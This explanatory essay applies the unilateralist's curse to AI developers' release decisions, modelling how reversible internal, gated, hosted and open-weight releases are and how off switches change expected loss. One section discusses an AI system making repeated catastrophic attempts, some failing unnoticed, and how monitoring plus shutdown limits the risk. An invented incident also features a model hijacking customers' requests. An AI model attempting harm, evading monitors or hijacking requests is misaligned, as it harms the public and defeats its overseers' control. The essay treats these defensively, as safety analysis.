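# Reversible and irreversible AI actions in models of unilateral risk-taking

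## The model in which the most optimistic developer decides

The unilateralist's curse is a tendency for groups of well-meaning actors to take harmful steps too often when any one of them can act alone. Nobody has to be reckless for this to happen, because the group acts as soon as one member overrates the step badly enough, and that becomes more likely as the group grows. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave the idea its standard form. Its examples include Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859, partly for hunting. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large stretches of farmland.

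AI developers are in a similar position. Several companies build systems of roughly equal ability, each decides for itself what to release and to whom, and a bad decision affects people who had no say in it. In effect, the decision falls to the most optimistic developer, the one with the highest estimate of the step's value. In the standard version of the curse, the one-shot model, someone takes the step once and no one can reverse it. Austin's rabbits fit that description, but many of the things AI companies do fit it less well. A company can switch off a system that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that strangers have downloaded. How far the curse applies to AI therefore depends on how much of a mistake the developer can undo. The one-shot model is the natural place to start because it leaves out that possibility.

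### The formula

Suppose N developers are each considering the same step, such as releasing a model with a dangerous skill. The step has a true value V*, measured for the world as a whole rather than for the developer, which is positive if the step does more good than harm and negative if it does the reverse. Nobody knows V*, but each developer has an estimate of it equal to V* plus a random error d. The errors are independent, and F(d) is the probability that an error is d or lower. A developer goes ahead if its estimate is above zero.

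Take a harmful step, so that V* is negative. A developer misjudges it only if its error is large enough to lift the estimate past zero, which means an error greater than −V*. It holds back, correctly, with probability F(−V*). Since the errors are independent, all N developers hold back with probability F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. Anything short of unanimous restraint means that the step happens, so the chance of a wrongful step is

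P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

To put numbers in, let the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and let V* = −1, so that the harm is about as large as a typical error of judgment. F(1) is 0.841. A lone developer then goes wrong about 16% of the time. With four developers the chance that all hold back is 0.841^4, or 0.501, and the chance of a wrongful step is 49.9%, which Bostrom and colleagues round up to "passing 50%". With five it is 58%. The same arithmetic for milder and worse steps gives this:

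| Developers able to act | V* = −0.5 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 52% | 29% | 5% |
| 4 | 77% | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 21% |

The last column is the most worrying because, although a single developer would almost never make such a large mistake, at least one of ten developers would make it one time in five.

Multiplying P by V* gives the expected loss. With five developers and normally distributed errors, the loss is greatest when V* is close to −1, because milder mistakes are common but do little harm, and worse ones are rare. This result depends on the thin tails of the normal distribution. There is reason to think large errors of judgment are more common than that distribution implies, which would shift the expected loss towards disasters. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that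 extreme disasters leave little data, so actors' estimates of them depend on the theoretical model each actor favours, and their estimates differ widely.

The footnotes to an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) contain two further results. The first is that P approaches 1 as N grows, unless errors have an upper limit and the step is so bad that even the largest error couldn't make it look good. The second is that the group is biased towards action even though no individual developer is, because a good step goes untaken only if every developer underrates it enough to think it harmful. At V* = +1 with five developers, that happens about once in ten thousand cases.

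Together, the five developers have enough information to usually avoid the V* = −1 step. If they averaged their estimates and acted on the average, they would take it about 1% of the time. With a simple majority vote, they would take it about 3% of the time. This is the logic of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about why the pooled judgment of many fairly competent people tends to be right. Bostrom and colleagues call the curse the obverse of this theorem. As the group grows, the average estimate gets more accurate while the highest gets less accurate, and the highest estimate determines whether the step is taken when anyone can act alone.

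The formula assumes that developers' errors are independent. Real developers read the same research and run similar tests, so their errors overlap, and the true chance of a mistake lies somewhere between the figure for one developer and the figure for N. The formula also assumes that developers ignore one another. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to build artificial general intelligence, uses the curse's name for a different mechanism, in which a developer moves sooner the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, because it fears that a less careful rival will get there first. That may well describe the industry, but it results from rivalry and would persist even if every estimate were perfect, whereas the unilateralist's curse results from errors in the estimates and would persist even among friendly developers.

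### Auctions, and a higher bar for acting

Economists knew the same arithmetic from auctions. In 1971 three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, tried to explain why drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico had earned the industry so little. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) sets out their answer. An oil field is worth about the same to whoever drills it, but each company's geologists make a different guess at how much oil is there. The company with the highest guess tends to bid most and win. Even if the guesses are right on average, the winning guess is usually too high. A company that judges its geologists by the fields it won has a skewed sample. As Thaler and Imas (2025) explain in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*, it won only where its own experts were unusually hopeful.

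Thaler describes experiments in which Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8, to business students in 48 sealed-bid auctions. The students' average estimate of the value was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. A group can underestimate value on average and still produce a winner who overpays. Similarly, even if most AI developers underestimate the value of a step, the most optimistic one may still take it.

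Kagel and Levin varied the number of bidders. People in groups of three to five made about 65% of the profit that ideal bidding would have earned. In groups of six or seven, they lost 88 cents per auction, where ideal bidding would have made $4.68. A bidder who faces more rivals should trust a winning estimate less, but these bidders became more aggressive. Developers would presumably find caution even harder to learn, because the bidders bore their own losses, while a developer that misjudges a step spreads the loss over everyone.

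Sensible bidders protect themselves by shading their bids. They ask what the field is worth supposing that they win, which is to say supposing that everyone else thought less of it. A developer can ask the matching question: what is this step worth, supposing that mine is the most favourable estimate anyone has made? In practice the answer amounts to a higher action threshold, the estimate above which a developer goes ahead. In place of zero, the developer requires some positive number T. The best T is the one that maximises

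∫ V × g(V) × [1 − F(T − V)^N] dV

where g(V) describes how common steps of value V are before anyone has examined them. The bracket is the chance that at least one developer clears the bar, so the integral is the average value that the group obtains from all the steps it might face. Bostrom and colleagues solve it for the case where values and errors both follow a normal curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The best threshold is 0.54 for two developers and 1 for four. A developer with no company needs no adjustment at all.

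With four developers and a threshold of 1, the chance that someone takes the V* = −1 step drops from 50% to 9%. The higher threshold also blocks some good steps, so a mildly good one, with V* = +0.5, goes ahead 77% of the time instead of 99%. The exact thresholds depend on the assumed mix of good and bad steps, and the right threshold is lower in a field where most steps are good. They also depend on every developer adopting the same threshold. If one of the four raises its threshold to 1 and the other three don't, the chance of the harmful step falls only to 42%.

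That weakness is one reason why Bostrom and colleagues frame their recommendation in terms of the group. Under their principle of conformity, when each member of a group could take or block a step alone, anyone acting for the common good should become less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. Developers could comply by pooling their evidence before deciding, by each adjusting its own threshold as above, or by deferring to a vote, a law or an established custom, even while privately disagreeing with the result. Bostrom and colleagues give the historical example of the 1974 moratorium, in which American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until a conference at Asilomar the following February had settled some rules for it. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* disputes the principle, arguing that in most areas lone action does far more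 good than harm.

### Acts that can be undone

All of these calculations treat a mistake as final. Bostrom and colleagues note that they chose examples that are probably irreversible, and that irreversibility makes the unilateralist's curse more severe. They write that the problem "remains in a milder form" for acts that can be undone, for three reasons. Undoing a mistake uses up resources. If the bad consequences are hard to see, they may occur before anyone notices that there is something to undo. Actors who disagree may also repeatedly reverse and restore the same action.

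The second of these is probably the most serious for AI. The person best placed to reverse a step is usually the person who took it. In the one-shot model, that is the person with the most inflated estimate, who is therefore likely to need the most evidence before changing course.

Armstrong reaches a compatible view by considering regulation. He thinks the unilateralist's curse matters little for a new technology if its maker or regulators can control problems quickly. He worries more about a large technology company releasing a popular product to many people at once, because popularity makes the product hard to regulate away afterwards. His short 2016 list of areas that call for extra caution includes future artificial intelligence.

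The formula includes none of this. In both the 2013 and 2016 versions, the act either happens or does not, its value is a single number, V*, and the expected loss is V* times P. The formula has no term for when anyone notices the harm or how much of it they reverse, so it does not quantify "sharper" or "milder."

It is better to model the undoing of a step separately than to include it in V*. If V* stood for the value of the step after any undoing, the formula might still apply, but each developer's estimate would include a guess about how quickly it would notice a problem and how cleanly it could withdraw, and the developer could be over-optimistic about that too. Modelling the undoing separately requires two more quantities. The unrecoverable share is the part of a mistake's total harm that remains even if the developer withdraws the step at once. The withdrawal delay is the time the developer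 takes to notice the harm, decide to act and carry out the decision. In the one-shot model, the unrecoverable share is 100% and the delay makes no difference.

### Five kinds of step

How much a developer can undo depends mostly on who holds the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists seven levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. A coarser division is enough to show what a developer can undo.

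The most contained step is internal use, where a company runs a model that it has not released, on its own premises or on rented machines. Outsiders cannot use the model, and the company can stop running it at any time.

The next option is gated access, in which the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls and admits only approved users. Anthropic chose this for its Mythos model in 2026 because of cybersecurity concerns (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). The usual argument for gated access is that it gives defenders a head start. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models this as a game between a defender who repairs software flaws and an attacker who exploits them. If the developer gives the new model to the defender first, the attacker must use the previous generation while the defender rolls out repairs. Across the model upgrades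 in the study, giving the defender early access was the developer's best choice in 80% to 95% of simulated cases. The figure was highest for the upgrade from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, where the typical head start was 12 rounds.

Hosted access opens the same arrangement to the public. People use the model through an app or a programming interface (API), and the weights stay where they were. According to Zhang, the developer can still update the safety filters, watch how people use the model, cut off particular users, or shut the whole system down. Internal use, gated access and hosted access are all retractable steps in the sense that the developer can later end access to the model, though it may not be able to end the effects of that access.

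Open-weight release means publishing the weights for anyone to download, and none of the remedies Zhang lists is available for it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits this with putting off many casual users, but anyone who has already saved a copy can keep it, change it and pass it on. Because the release is permanent, it is the AI decision that most resembles Austin's release of rabbits. The number of developers able to make that decision, N in the formula, also grows quickly. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. A developer that decides against publishing a model with a given skill may therefore find within the year that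 several others face the same choice.

A developer does not choose the last kind, theft or leak. The effect is similar to an open-weight release, except that the copy may go to a single thief, who has no reputation to protect and can strip out the safeguards of a model that its makers never meant to publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A company that uses its model only internally still has weights worth stealing, so even the most contained step has some chance of becoming irreversible.

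## What has to be undone before a step counts as reversed

Switching off a hosted model stops people from using it but doesn't undo what they have already done with it. Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, found the same difficulty with nuclear power in India, France and the United States. Bergen considers a technology reversible only if a society can both stop its further spread and undo the bad results it has already had. A country that closes its reactors meets only the first condition, because it still has the nuclear waste.

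For AI models, it helps to divide these two conditions further, because four things can persist after a release. The first is people's access to the model. The second is copies of the weights held by anyone other than the developer. The third is the model's effects, including harm already done and any dependence on the model that has formed. The fourth is the knowledge others gained by using the model or by seeing that someone could build it.

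### One model, four partial reversals

Suppose a developer releases a public app that runs on a model unusually good at finding flaws in the software that runs water plants. The developer also gives the model's weights to one partner company, which runs the model on its own machines. Within six weeks, attackers have used the app to compile a list of flaws and damage two plants. Several plant operators have come to rely on the model for maintenance, and rival companies have worked out roughly how the developer trained it.

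If the developer closes the app, public access ends, but the partner still has its copy, the plants are still damaged and the attackers still have their list. If the developer persuades the partner to delete its copy but leaves the app open, there are no outside copies, but the attackers can carry on as before. The deletion is also hard to confirm. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on protecting personal data in trained models, classes both openly published weights and weights shared with a known partner as releases that a provider cannot withdraw.

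The plants could repair the damage and the operators could go back to their old maintenance tools. This would reverse the effects but leave the app and the copy in place. Alternatively, the software makers could fix every flaw on the attackers' list, which would make the list useless even if nobody had closed the app or repaired the plants.

Other knowledge does not expire like this. The rival companies still know how to train such a model. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He kept quiet at first, then told colleagues when war broke out, which set off the British atomic bomb project. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, but leaving could not undo what he had told his colleagues.

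### What has to happen, and in what order

Even when a developer can reverse a step, five things have to happen: the harm has to show, someone has to notice it, someone with authority has to decide to act, staff have to carry out the decision, and others have to avoid repeating the step. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) worked through most of this sequence for hosted models in *Deployment Corrections*, partly by inventing incidents and asking how a company would respond.

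Harm can take a long time to show. In one of these invented incidents, a model is in safe commercial use for a long period until the company raises the number of requests customers can make per hour. Hobbyists had been building software that lets the model work on its own, but the software kept stalling at the old limit. With the higher limit it works, many products follow, and someone uses them to destabilise a small country's government. Testing before release would not have found this danger, because it came from a later change. Some harms, such as gradual effects on jobs, may never look like an incident.

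The company in that story learns from journalists what has happened. Its own monitoring could easily have missed it, since a popular model produces more data than a security team can read, and a team that receives too many false alarms starts to ignore them. Patient attackers can also space out their activity so that no single event looks suspicious. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot trace a particular misuse back to its source.

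Someone then has to decide whether to intervene. In another of the invented incidents, a model starts hijacking other customers' requests at one in the morning. An automatic limit cuts off most users, and by five the security team understands the problem, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader shuts the model down without them because a written plan allows it. Many real companies may be less well prepared. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes current responses to AI incidents as fragmented and sometimes improvised, and calls for standard plans that cover when to cut off access or return to an earlier version. Companies also have commercial reasons to hesitate.

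Medicine has a much longer record of such decisions. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found a median of 8 years from a drug's launch to the first report of the side effect, and another 6 years from that report to the first withdrawal in any country. For drugs launched after 1960, the medians were 4 and 3 years. Quicker reports did not lead to quicker withdrawals, which suggests that better monitoring would shorten only part of an AI developer's withdrawal delay. In 71% of cases the best evidence was case reports, so some of the delay probably reflected doubt about whether the drug had caused the harm. An AI company can act faster than a drug regulator, but it will often face the same doubt.

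Carrying out the decision is easiest when the developer runs every copy itself, because partners that host the model would also have to act. If the developer chooses a milder measure than a shutdown, such as banning some users or limiting requests, some of the danger may remain. In a third invented incident, a company considers limiting its model to approved customers but decides against it because attackers could break into those customers' accounts. Speed matters too, as a software fault in 2012 cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that contracts promising customers a minimum level of service could push a company to restore a dangerous model too soon.

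Finally, a withdrawal achieves little if someone else takes the same step. Of the 462 medicines, companies and regulators withdrew only 43 worldwide and 179 in just one country. A country can also repeat a step it has reversed. Sweden withdrew the painkiller metamizole in 1974, allowed it again in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999 (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015, *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*).

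The formula for the unilateralist's curse gives a rough idea of how often one AI developer could repeat another's harmful step. Suppose there are five developers and the step has V* = −1. In 31% of the cases where at least one developer misjudges the step as good, at least one other does too. With ten developers, this rises to 59%. So if the first developer withdraws and the others learn nothing from it, another is often ready to take the same step. Rivals would probably learn something from a public withdrawal, which would lower these figures, but they might also see a business opportunity.

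### Impossible to reverse, or too expensive

People use "irreversible" both for things that nobody could ever undo and for things that would cost too much to undo. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) examined 91 scientific papers that made substantial use of the idea and found that about three quarters never defined it. Some papers used the word for changes that can never be reversed, such as the extinction of a species. Others used it for changes that might reverse eventually, but not on a timescale that matters to people.

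In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) notes that every act is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs one way. He suggests that reversibility is usually a continuum, and that the useful question is how much a reversal would cost. People can restore many lost forests at a price, but they cannot bring back anyone killed by air pollution. Economists have a related idea, the sunk cost, which is money a buyer cannot get back. A company that buys computers can resell them only at a loss, so the purchase is partly irreversible.

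Deploying a hosted model is practically irreversible once hospitals or banks depend on it. The developer can still switch it off, but doing so might cause more damage than leaving it on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that an organisation can keep the legal right and the technical means to stop an AI system and still have no workable alternative to it.

The loss of human skill could make a step harder to reverse. In the model in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), people relearn a skill at a rate that depends on how much of it they still have, so a group that has lost nearly all of it hardly recovers even after the AI is gone. That result follows from the chosen equations, and real skills may come back more easily, for instance if a few experts remain to teach everyone else.

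Once weights have been downloaded, their release is closer to strictly irreversible. The authorities could in principle erase every copy, but they would never know that they had found them all. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, calls a loss irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state, or if what people can do is not enough, and similarly notes that outsiders may never be able to tell whether it is enough. Withholding weights is easier to reverse, because the developer can still publish them later.

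Whether a step can be reversed affects when precautions are useful. Hospitals that use an AI system can keep a fallback and practise using it, which makes it easier to shut the AI system down later. After an open-weight release, the developer can publish a safer version, but it has no way to make anyone switch, so most of its precautions have to come before the release. American environmental law similarly requires federal agencies to discuss irreversible commitments of resources before making them.

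Permanence alone is not a reason to avoid a step. Sunstein points out that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, and he argues that irreversibility mostly makes an already serious harm worse. Caution can also do permanent harm. If a developer withholds a model that would have helped water plants repair their software, it cannot later restore the months they lost. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, recommends giving something up to keep the option of preventing an irreversible harm, but what is given up may include permanent losses like this one.

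### The same release in different circumstances

The same step can be easy to reverse at one time and hard at another, because the cost of reversing it changes. In *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, Verbruggen (2013) says the degree of reversibility depends on how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke the action, and how easily something else can replace what was lost. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, before other companies had built anything important on it. A model that has been on sale for two years is likely to have many more businesses relying on it.

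If customers can easily switch to another model, a withdrawal hurts them less, so the developer can withdraw sooner. But attackers can switch too, so the withdrawal also does less good. Zhang reports that when OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Even if OpenAI could have recalled gpt-oss, anyone looking for that knowledge could have downloaded one of the others. These substitutes may not have been perfect, since OpenAI still concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new capabilities in this area.

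The reason a substitute exists also matters. If it was already available, the release added little harm, so withdrawing the model removes little. If rivals built it because the release showed them how, the release also caused the harm from their models, and the first developer cannot undo that harm by switching off its own model.

Even after weights are published, the number of people who can use them depends on the model's size. The largest models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run or modify, so Tse and colleagues expect most misuse of frontier open-weight models to come from well-resourced actors. A small model that runs on a laptop is harder to contain. As computers get cheaper, more of the people who saved a large model will be able to run it.

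The table provisionally sorts the five kinds of step by what the developer can reverse. This sorting will be tested against the record of actual releases, withdrawals and thefts.

| Step | Access | Copies | Effects | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Developer can end it | None outside, barring theft | Mostly inside the company, unless the model acts on outside systems | Mostly stays with staff |
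| Gated access | Developer can end it, user by user | None outside, unless a partner holds the weights | Past harm remains; dependence limited to approved users | Approved users keep what they learned |
| Hosted access | Developer can end it, at a cost that grows with dependence | None outside, barring theft or a partner's copy | Past harm remains; dependence can be widespread | Public and rivals keep what they learned |
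| Open-weight release | Developer cannot end it | Permanent | Harm can continue after the developer regrets the release | Permanent, and anyone can study the weights |
| Theft or leak | Developer cannot end the holder's access | Permanent, in unknown hands | Depend on the holder, and may stay hidden | Holder can study the weights; others may learn nothing |

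## What a mistake costs when part of it can be undone

The one-shot model counts the full harm of a bad step every time someone takes it. A developer that can withdraw the step should cause less harm. How much less depends on how much of the harm can't be undone, the delay before withdrawal, and the cost of withdrawing. The formula below, which combines these factors, is an original illustration rather than a published result. Nobody has measured its inputs for a real AI system, so its results are more useful for comparison than as individual figures.

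### The expected loss from one mistake

Let L be the total harm a bad step would do if nobody ever withdrew it, and let k be the share of that harm that can't be undone. In the water-plant example, that share would include the harm from the list of software flaws that attackers had already compiled. The rest of the harm, (1 − k)L, builds up at a steady rate for as long as the step stays in place.

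The formula discounts future harm at a rate r per year, because later harm usually gets less weight. With r = 0.1, a harm of 0.1 every year forever adds up to 1 in today's terms. A constant harm that lasts forever and totals (1 − k)L in today's terms is therefore (1 − k)L × r per year.

Now suppose the developer withdraws the step at a constant rate d, which makes the average withdrawal delay 1/d years. (In the original formula d stood for an error of judgment. From here on it is the withdrawal rate.) Withdrawal works like extra discounting, because the further ahead one looks, the more likely it is that the harm has already stopped. The stream's total falls from (1 − k)L to (1 − k)L × r/(r + d). Withdrawal also has a cost, c. Multiplying everything by P, the chance that anyone takes the bad step in the first place, gives

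Expected loss = P × [kL + (1 − k)L × r/(r + d) + c]

A permanent step can't be withdrawn and nothing can be recovered, so the formula reduces to P × L, as in the one-shot model.

Take five developers and a step with V* = −1, so that P is 0.578 and L is 1. Let r be 0.1 a year and c be 0.05. A permanent step then has an expected loss of 0.58. A retractable step has these:

| Average withdrawal delay | k = 0.05 | k = 0.2 | k = 0.5 |
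|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 0.333 | 0.376 | 0.463 |
| One year | 0.108 | 0.187 | 0.344 |
| One month | 0.062 | 0.148 | 0.321 |
| One day | 0.058 | 0.145 | 0.318 |

(The formula charges c in full from the start, which slightly overstates the loss when withdrawal is slow.)

With an unrecoverable share of k = 0.2, a developer that withdraws after an average of one month avoids about three quarters of the loss. Shortening that delay to a day reduces the loss by only 0.004, and even an instant withdrawal would leave a loss of 0.145. Cutting k to 0.05 reduces the loss by 0.086, more than twenty times as much as shortening the delay. The unrecoverable harm outweighs the harm that accumulates during the delay when the average delay is below about three years for k = 0.2, or below about seven months for k = 0.05.

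A developer that already has a working off switch should therefore work harder to limit what people can do with the model before anyone uses the switch. For example, it could admit a small group of users first, or warn software makers before launch so that any list of flaws goes out of date. It could also be more careful about launching at all, since P multiplies every term. If all five developers raised their action threshold from 0 to 1, they would forgo some good steps, but P would fall from 58% to 11%, and the loss with k = 0.2 and a one-month delay would fall from 0.148 to 0.028.

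Speed has little effect here only because harm is assumed to build up slowly. At a discount rate of 10%, half of a steady stream's total harm falls after the first seven years, so a month's delay makes little difference. Speed matters much more when harm comes quickly. Suppose half the recoverable harm would occur within a month of launch and the rest tailed off at the same rate. With k = 0.2, the expected loss would be 0.34 for an average delay of one month and 0.16 for a delay of one day. An AI model that helps attackers during the few weeks before software makers repair a flaw is closer to this case than one that slowly erodes students' skills.

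The cost of undoing, c, can also change the result. At 0.05, it is small compared with the 0.8 of harm that withdrawal could prevent. But c grows as hospitals or banks come to depend on the model, and once it exceeds the harm that withdrawal would prevent, the step is permanent in practice.

The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model something close to the unrecoverable share in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector of an economy can switch to a powerful new technology. A disaster may strike at an unpredictable time, revealing that the technology does more harm than good. Each sector using it then has some probability of being unable to switch back. The expected loss from adopting the technology rises in proportion to that probability, much as the first term of the formula rises with k.

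The two quantities differ slightly, however. A 20% chance of being stuck with all of the harm is as bad on average as a certainty of being stuck with 20% of it. The planner in the model cares only about averages and would treat them alike, but most people would probably find the first prospect worse if the harm were very large. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so L in the formula can rise from one generation of models to the next even if developers get no worse at withdrawing them. They find that faster improvement can be a reason to adopt the technology more slowly.

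### A catastrophe that arrives before the withdrawal

Some harms happen all at once. A model may do nothing terrible for months and then help someone carry out a single disastrous attack. Withdrawing the model prevents that harm only if the developer does it before the attack.

Suppose the catastrophe arrives at a constant rate h while the model is available, and the developer withdraws the model at rate d, independently. The chance that the catastrophe comes first is

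h/(h + d)

If the catastrophe would take ten years to arrive on average, the chance that it arrives before the withdrawal is 0.8% when the withdrawal takes a month on average and 0.03% when it takes a day. If the catastrophe would take only a month on average, those chances rise to 50% and 3%.

These small probabilities can matter more than all the gradual harm. Suppose the catastrophe is a hundred times as bad as the total harm in the earlier example and takes ten years on average to occur. With five developers and a 58% chance that one of them takes the step, the expected loss from the catastrophe is 0.48 if withdrawal takes a month and 0.016 if it takes a day. Withdrawing quickly is worth about a hundred times more here than it was against slow harm with k = 0.2. The advice to concentrate on the unrecoverable share therefore holds for steady harm, but a developer worried about a sudden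 disaster also has good reason to want a fast off switch.

A catastrophe will often give warning, because people or AI systems try and fail before they succeed, but the formula assumes it gives none. *Safety Cases* (2024), a report on how developers could justify the safety of advanced AI, considers parts of an AI system that could each cause a catastrophe alone. The report rejects treating these parts like the developers in the original formula, each with the same independent chance of going wrong, partly because the system's developers may see a failed attempt and react. If they shut everything down at the first clear attempt, the risk is roughly the chance that an attempt succeeds before they catch any.

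Shutting an AI down after a failed attempt can greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding and causing a catastrophe, a 60% chance of failing in a way the developer notices, and a 30% chance of failing unnoticed. Over twenty attempts, a developer that never reacts faces an 88% chance of catastrophe, while one that shuts the AI down after the first failure it notices faces a 14% chance. Shutdown can't reduce the risk below 10%, because the first attempt may succeed. Failures the developer doesn't notice can't prompt a shutdown, so monitoring is as important as the ability to shut the AI down.

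### How an off switch changes the decision to launch

So far the chance of a wrongful step, P, has stayed the same whether or not the developer can withdraw. But in practice, a company that knows it can switch a model off has less to lose by launching it, so it will probably launch on weaker evidence.

That response can be reasonable. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, compares reversible and irreversible adoption in a two-period model. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, does damage of 4 if it turns out to be harmful, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Immediate full adoption is then worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 39% when society can reverse its decision, but only below 15% when it cannot. (The 39% figure corrects a sign error in the draft, which prints a minus in the formula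 for the reversible case where its derivation requires a plus.) Part of the gap comes from what society learns by trying the technology. But Gans's model has a single decision-maker, and the result can be very different when several developers decide separately.

In another illustrative calculation, a step brings a gain of 1 if it is safe and a loss of 9 if it is harmful. Before anyone examines it, the step is equally likely to be safe or harmful. Each developer then gathers its own evidence and estimates how likely the step is to be safe. This confidence is expressed as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, so 50% confidence is 0 and 90% confidence, or odds of nine to one, is 2.2. The developers' log-odds follow a normal curve with mean +0.5 for a safe step and −0.5 for a harmful one, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The evidence is therefore fairly weak, and 31% of developers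 would think a harmful step more likely safe than not. The developers' evidence is independent, and there is only one attempt.

A developer that considers only its own evidence should go ahead if it is more than 90% confident, because the expected gain and loss are equal at 90%. If withdrawal reduces the loss from 9 to 2, this naive threshold falls to 67%. The loss would be 2 if, for example, 20% of the original loss were unrecoverable (1.8) and delay and the withdrawal itself added 0.2.

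The table gives the expected value to the world, averaged over safe and harmful steps.

| Developers | Permanent step, 90% threshold | Retractable step, 67% threshold | Retractable step, 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.095 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.115 | 0.037 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.054 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.007 | 0.085 |
| 6 | 0.027 | −0.042 | 0.099 |

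For a lone developer, the off switch raises expected value from 0.007 to 0.095. The developer is right to lower its threshold, because keeping the old one would yield only 0.019. With five naive developers, adding the off switch reduces expected value from 0.024 to 0.007. With six, the value is negative, so the world would be better off if nobody could take the step.

When the threshold falls from 90% to 67%, the chance that at least one of the five developers takes a safe step rises from 20% to 94%. The chance that at least one takes a harmful step also rises, from under 2% to 46%. Each mistake now does less than a quarter as much harm as before, but mistakes are more than 25 times as common. If the five had kept the 90% threshold, the off switch would have raised their expected value to 0.085.

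The best common threshold for the five developers is about 80%, which gives an expected value of about 0.18. It is higher than 67% because four refusals are strong evidence of harm. Under a 67% threshold, a developer holds back from a harmful step 88% of the time and from a safe one 58% of the time. If a developer is exactly 67% confident that a step is safe and then learns that the other four have all held back, its confidence should fall to about 27%. Under a common threshold of 80%, the same discovery should lower a borderline developer's confidence from 80% to 67%, which is just enough to justify going ahead.

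The permanent step needs much less correction. With a 90% threshold, nearly all developers hold back in nearly all cases, so four refusals lower a borderline developer's confidence only from 90% to 88%. The best common threshold is about 91%, barely above the naive 90%. In this example, the unilateralist's curse distorts the retractable step more than the permanent one, because developers are already cautious about the permanent step.

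This result depends partly on what evidence the developers have and whether they share it. If all five had the same evidence, they would act like a single developer, and the off switch would raise their expected value from 0.007 to 0.095. Real developers fall between having identical evidence and having fully independent evidence. If developers with independent evidence pooled it before deciding, their expected value would be 0.32, higher than with any threshold they could apply separately.

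The off switch can increase total expected harm only if the number of mistakes rises by a larger factor than the harm per mistake falls. In the earlier example with V* = −1, five developers already took the bad step 58% of the time. Even if they took it every time, an off switch that reduced the harm to a quarter would still leave everyone better off. The risk of increasing total harm is greatest for very harmful steps that developers now mostly avoid, because the number of mistakes can rise by the largest factor there.

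### Whether developers would really lower their thresholds

One objection is that no sensible developer would be this naive. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the game theory behind the curse, points out that rational altruists would adjust for the curse as sensible bidders do, by asking what the others' restraint implies. But if everyone does this, restraint becomes less informative, because the others may have held back out of caution rather than because their evidence was bad. In the essay's version, where evidence is either favourable or unfavourable, rational developers with favourable evidence can end up choosing at random whether to act. In the calculation above, where evidence comes in degrees, they would settle on the 80% threshold.

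The essay is right that the worst figures in the table depend on naive behaviour. It also cites evidence that people can reason in the more sophisticated way. Guarnaschelli and colleagues found signs of this in experimental juries, and Hendricks and colleagues found that companies bid quite rationally in federal auctions. These findings are more encouraging than those from laboratory auctions, where bidders lost money, perhaps because the companies had more practice.

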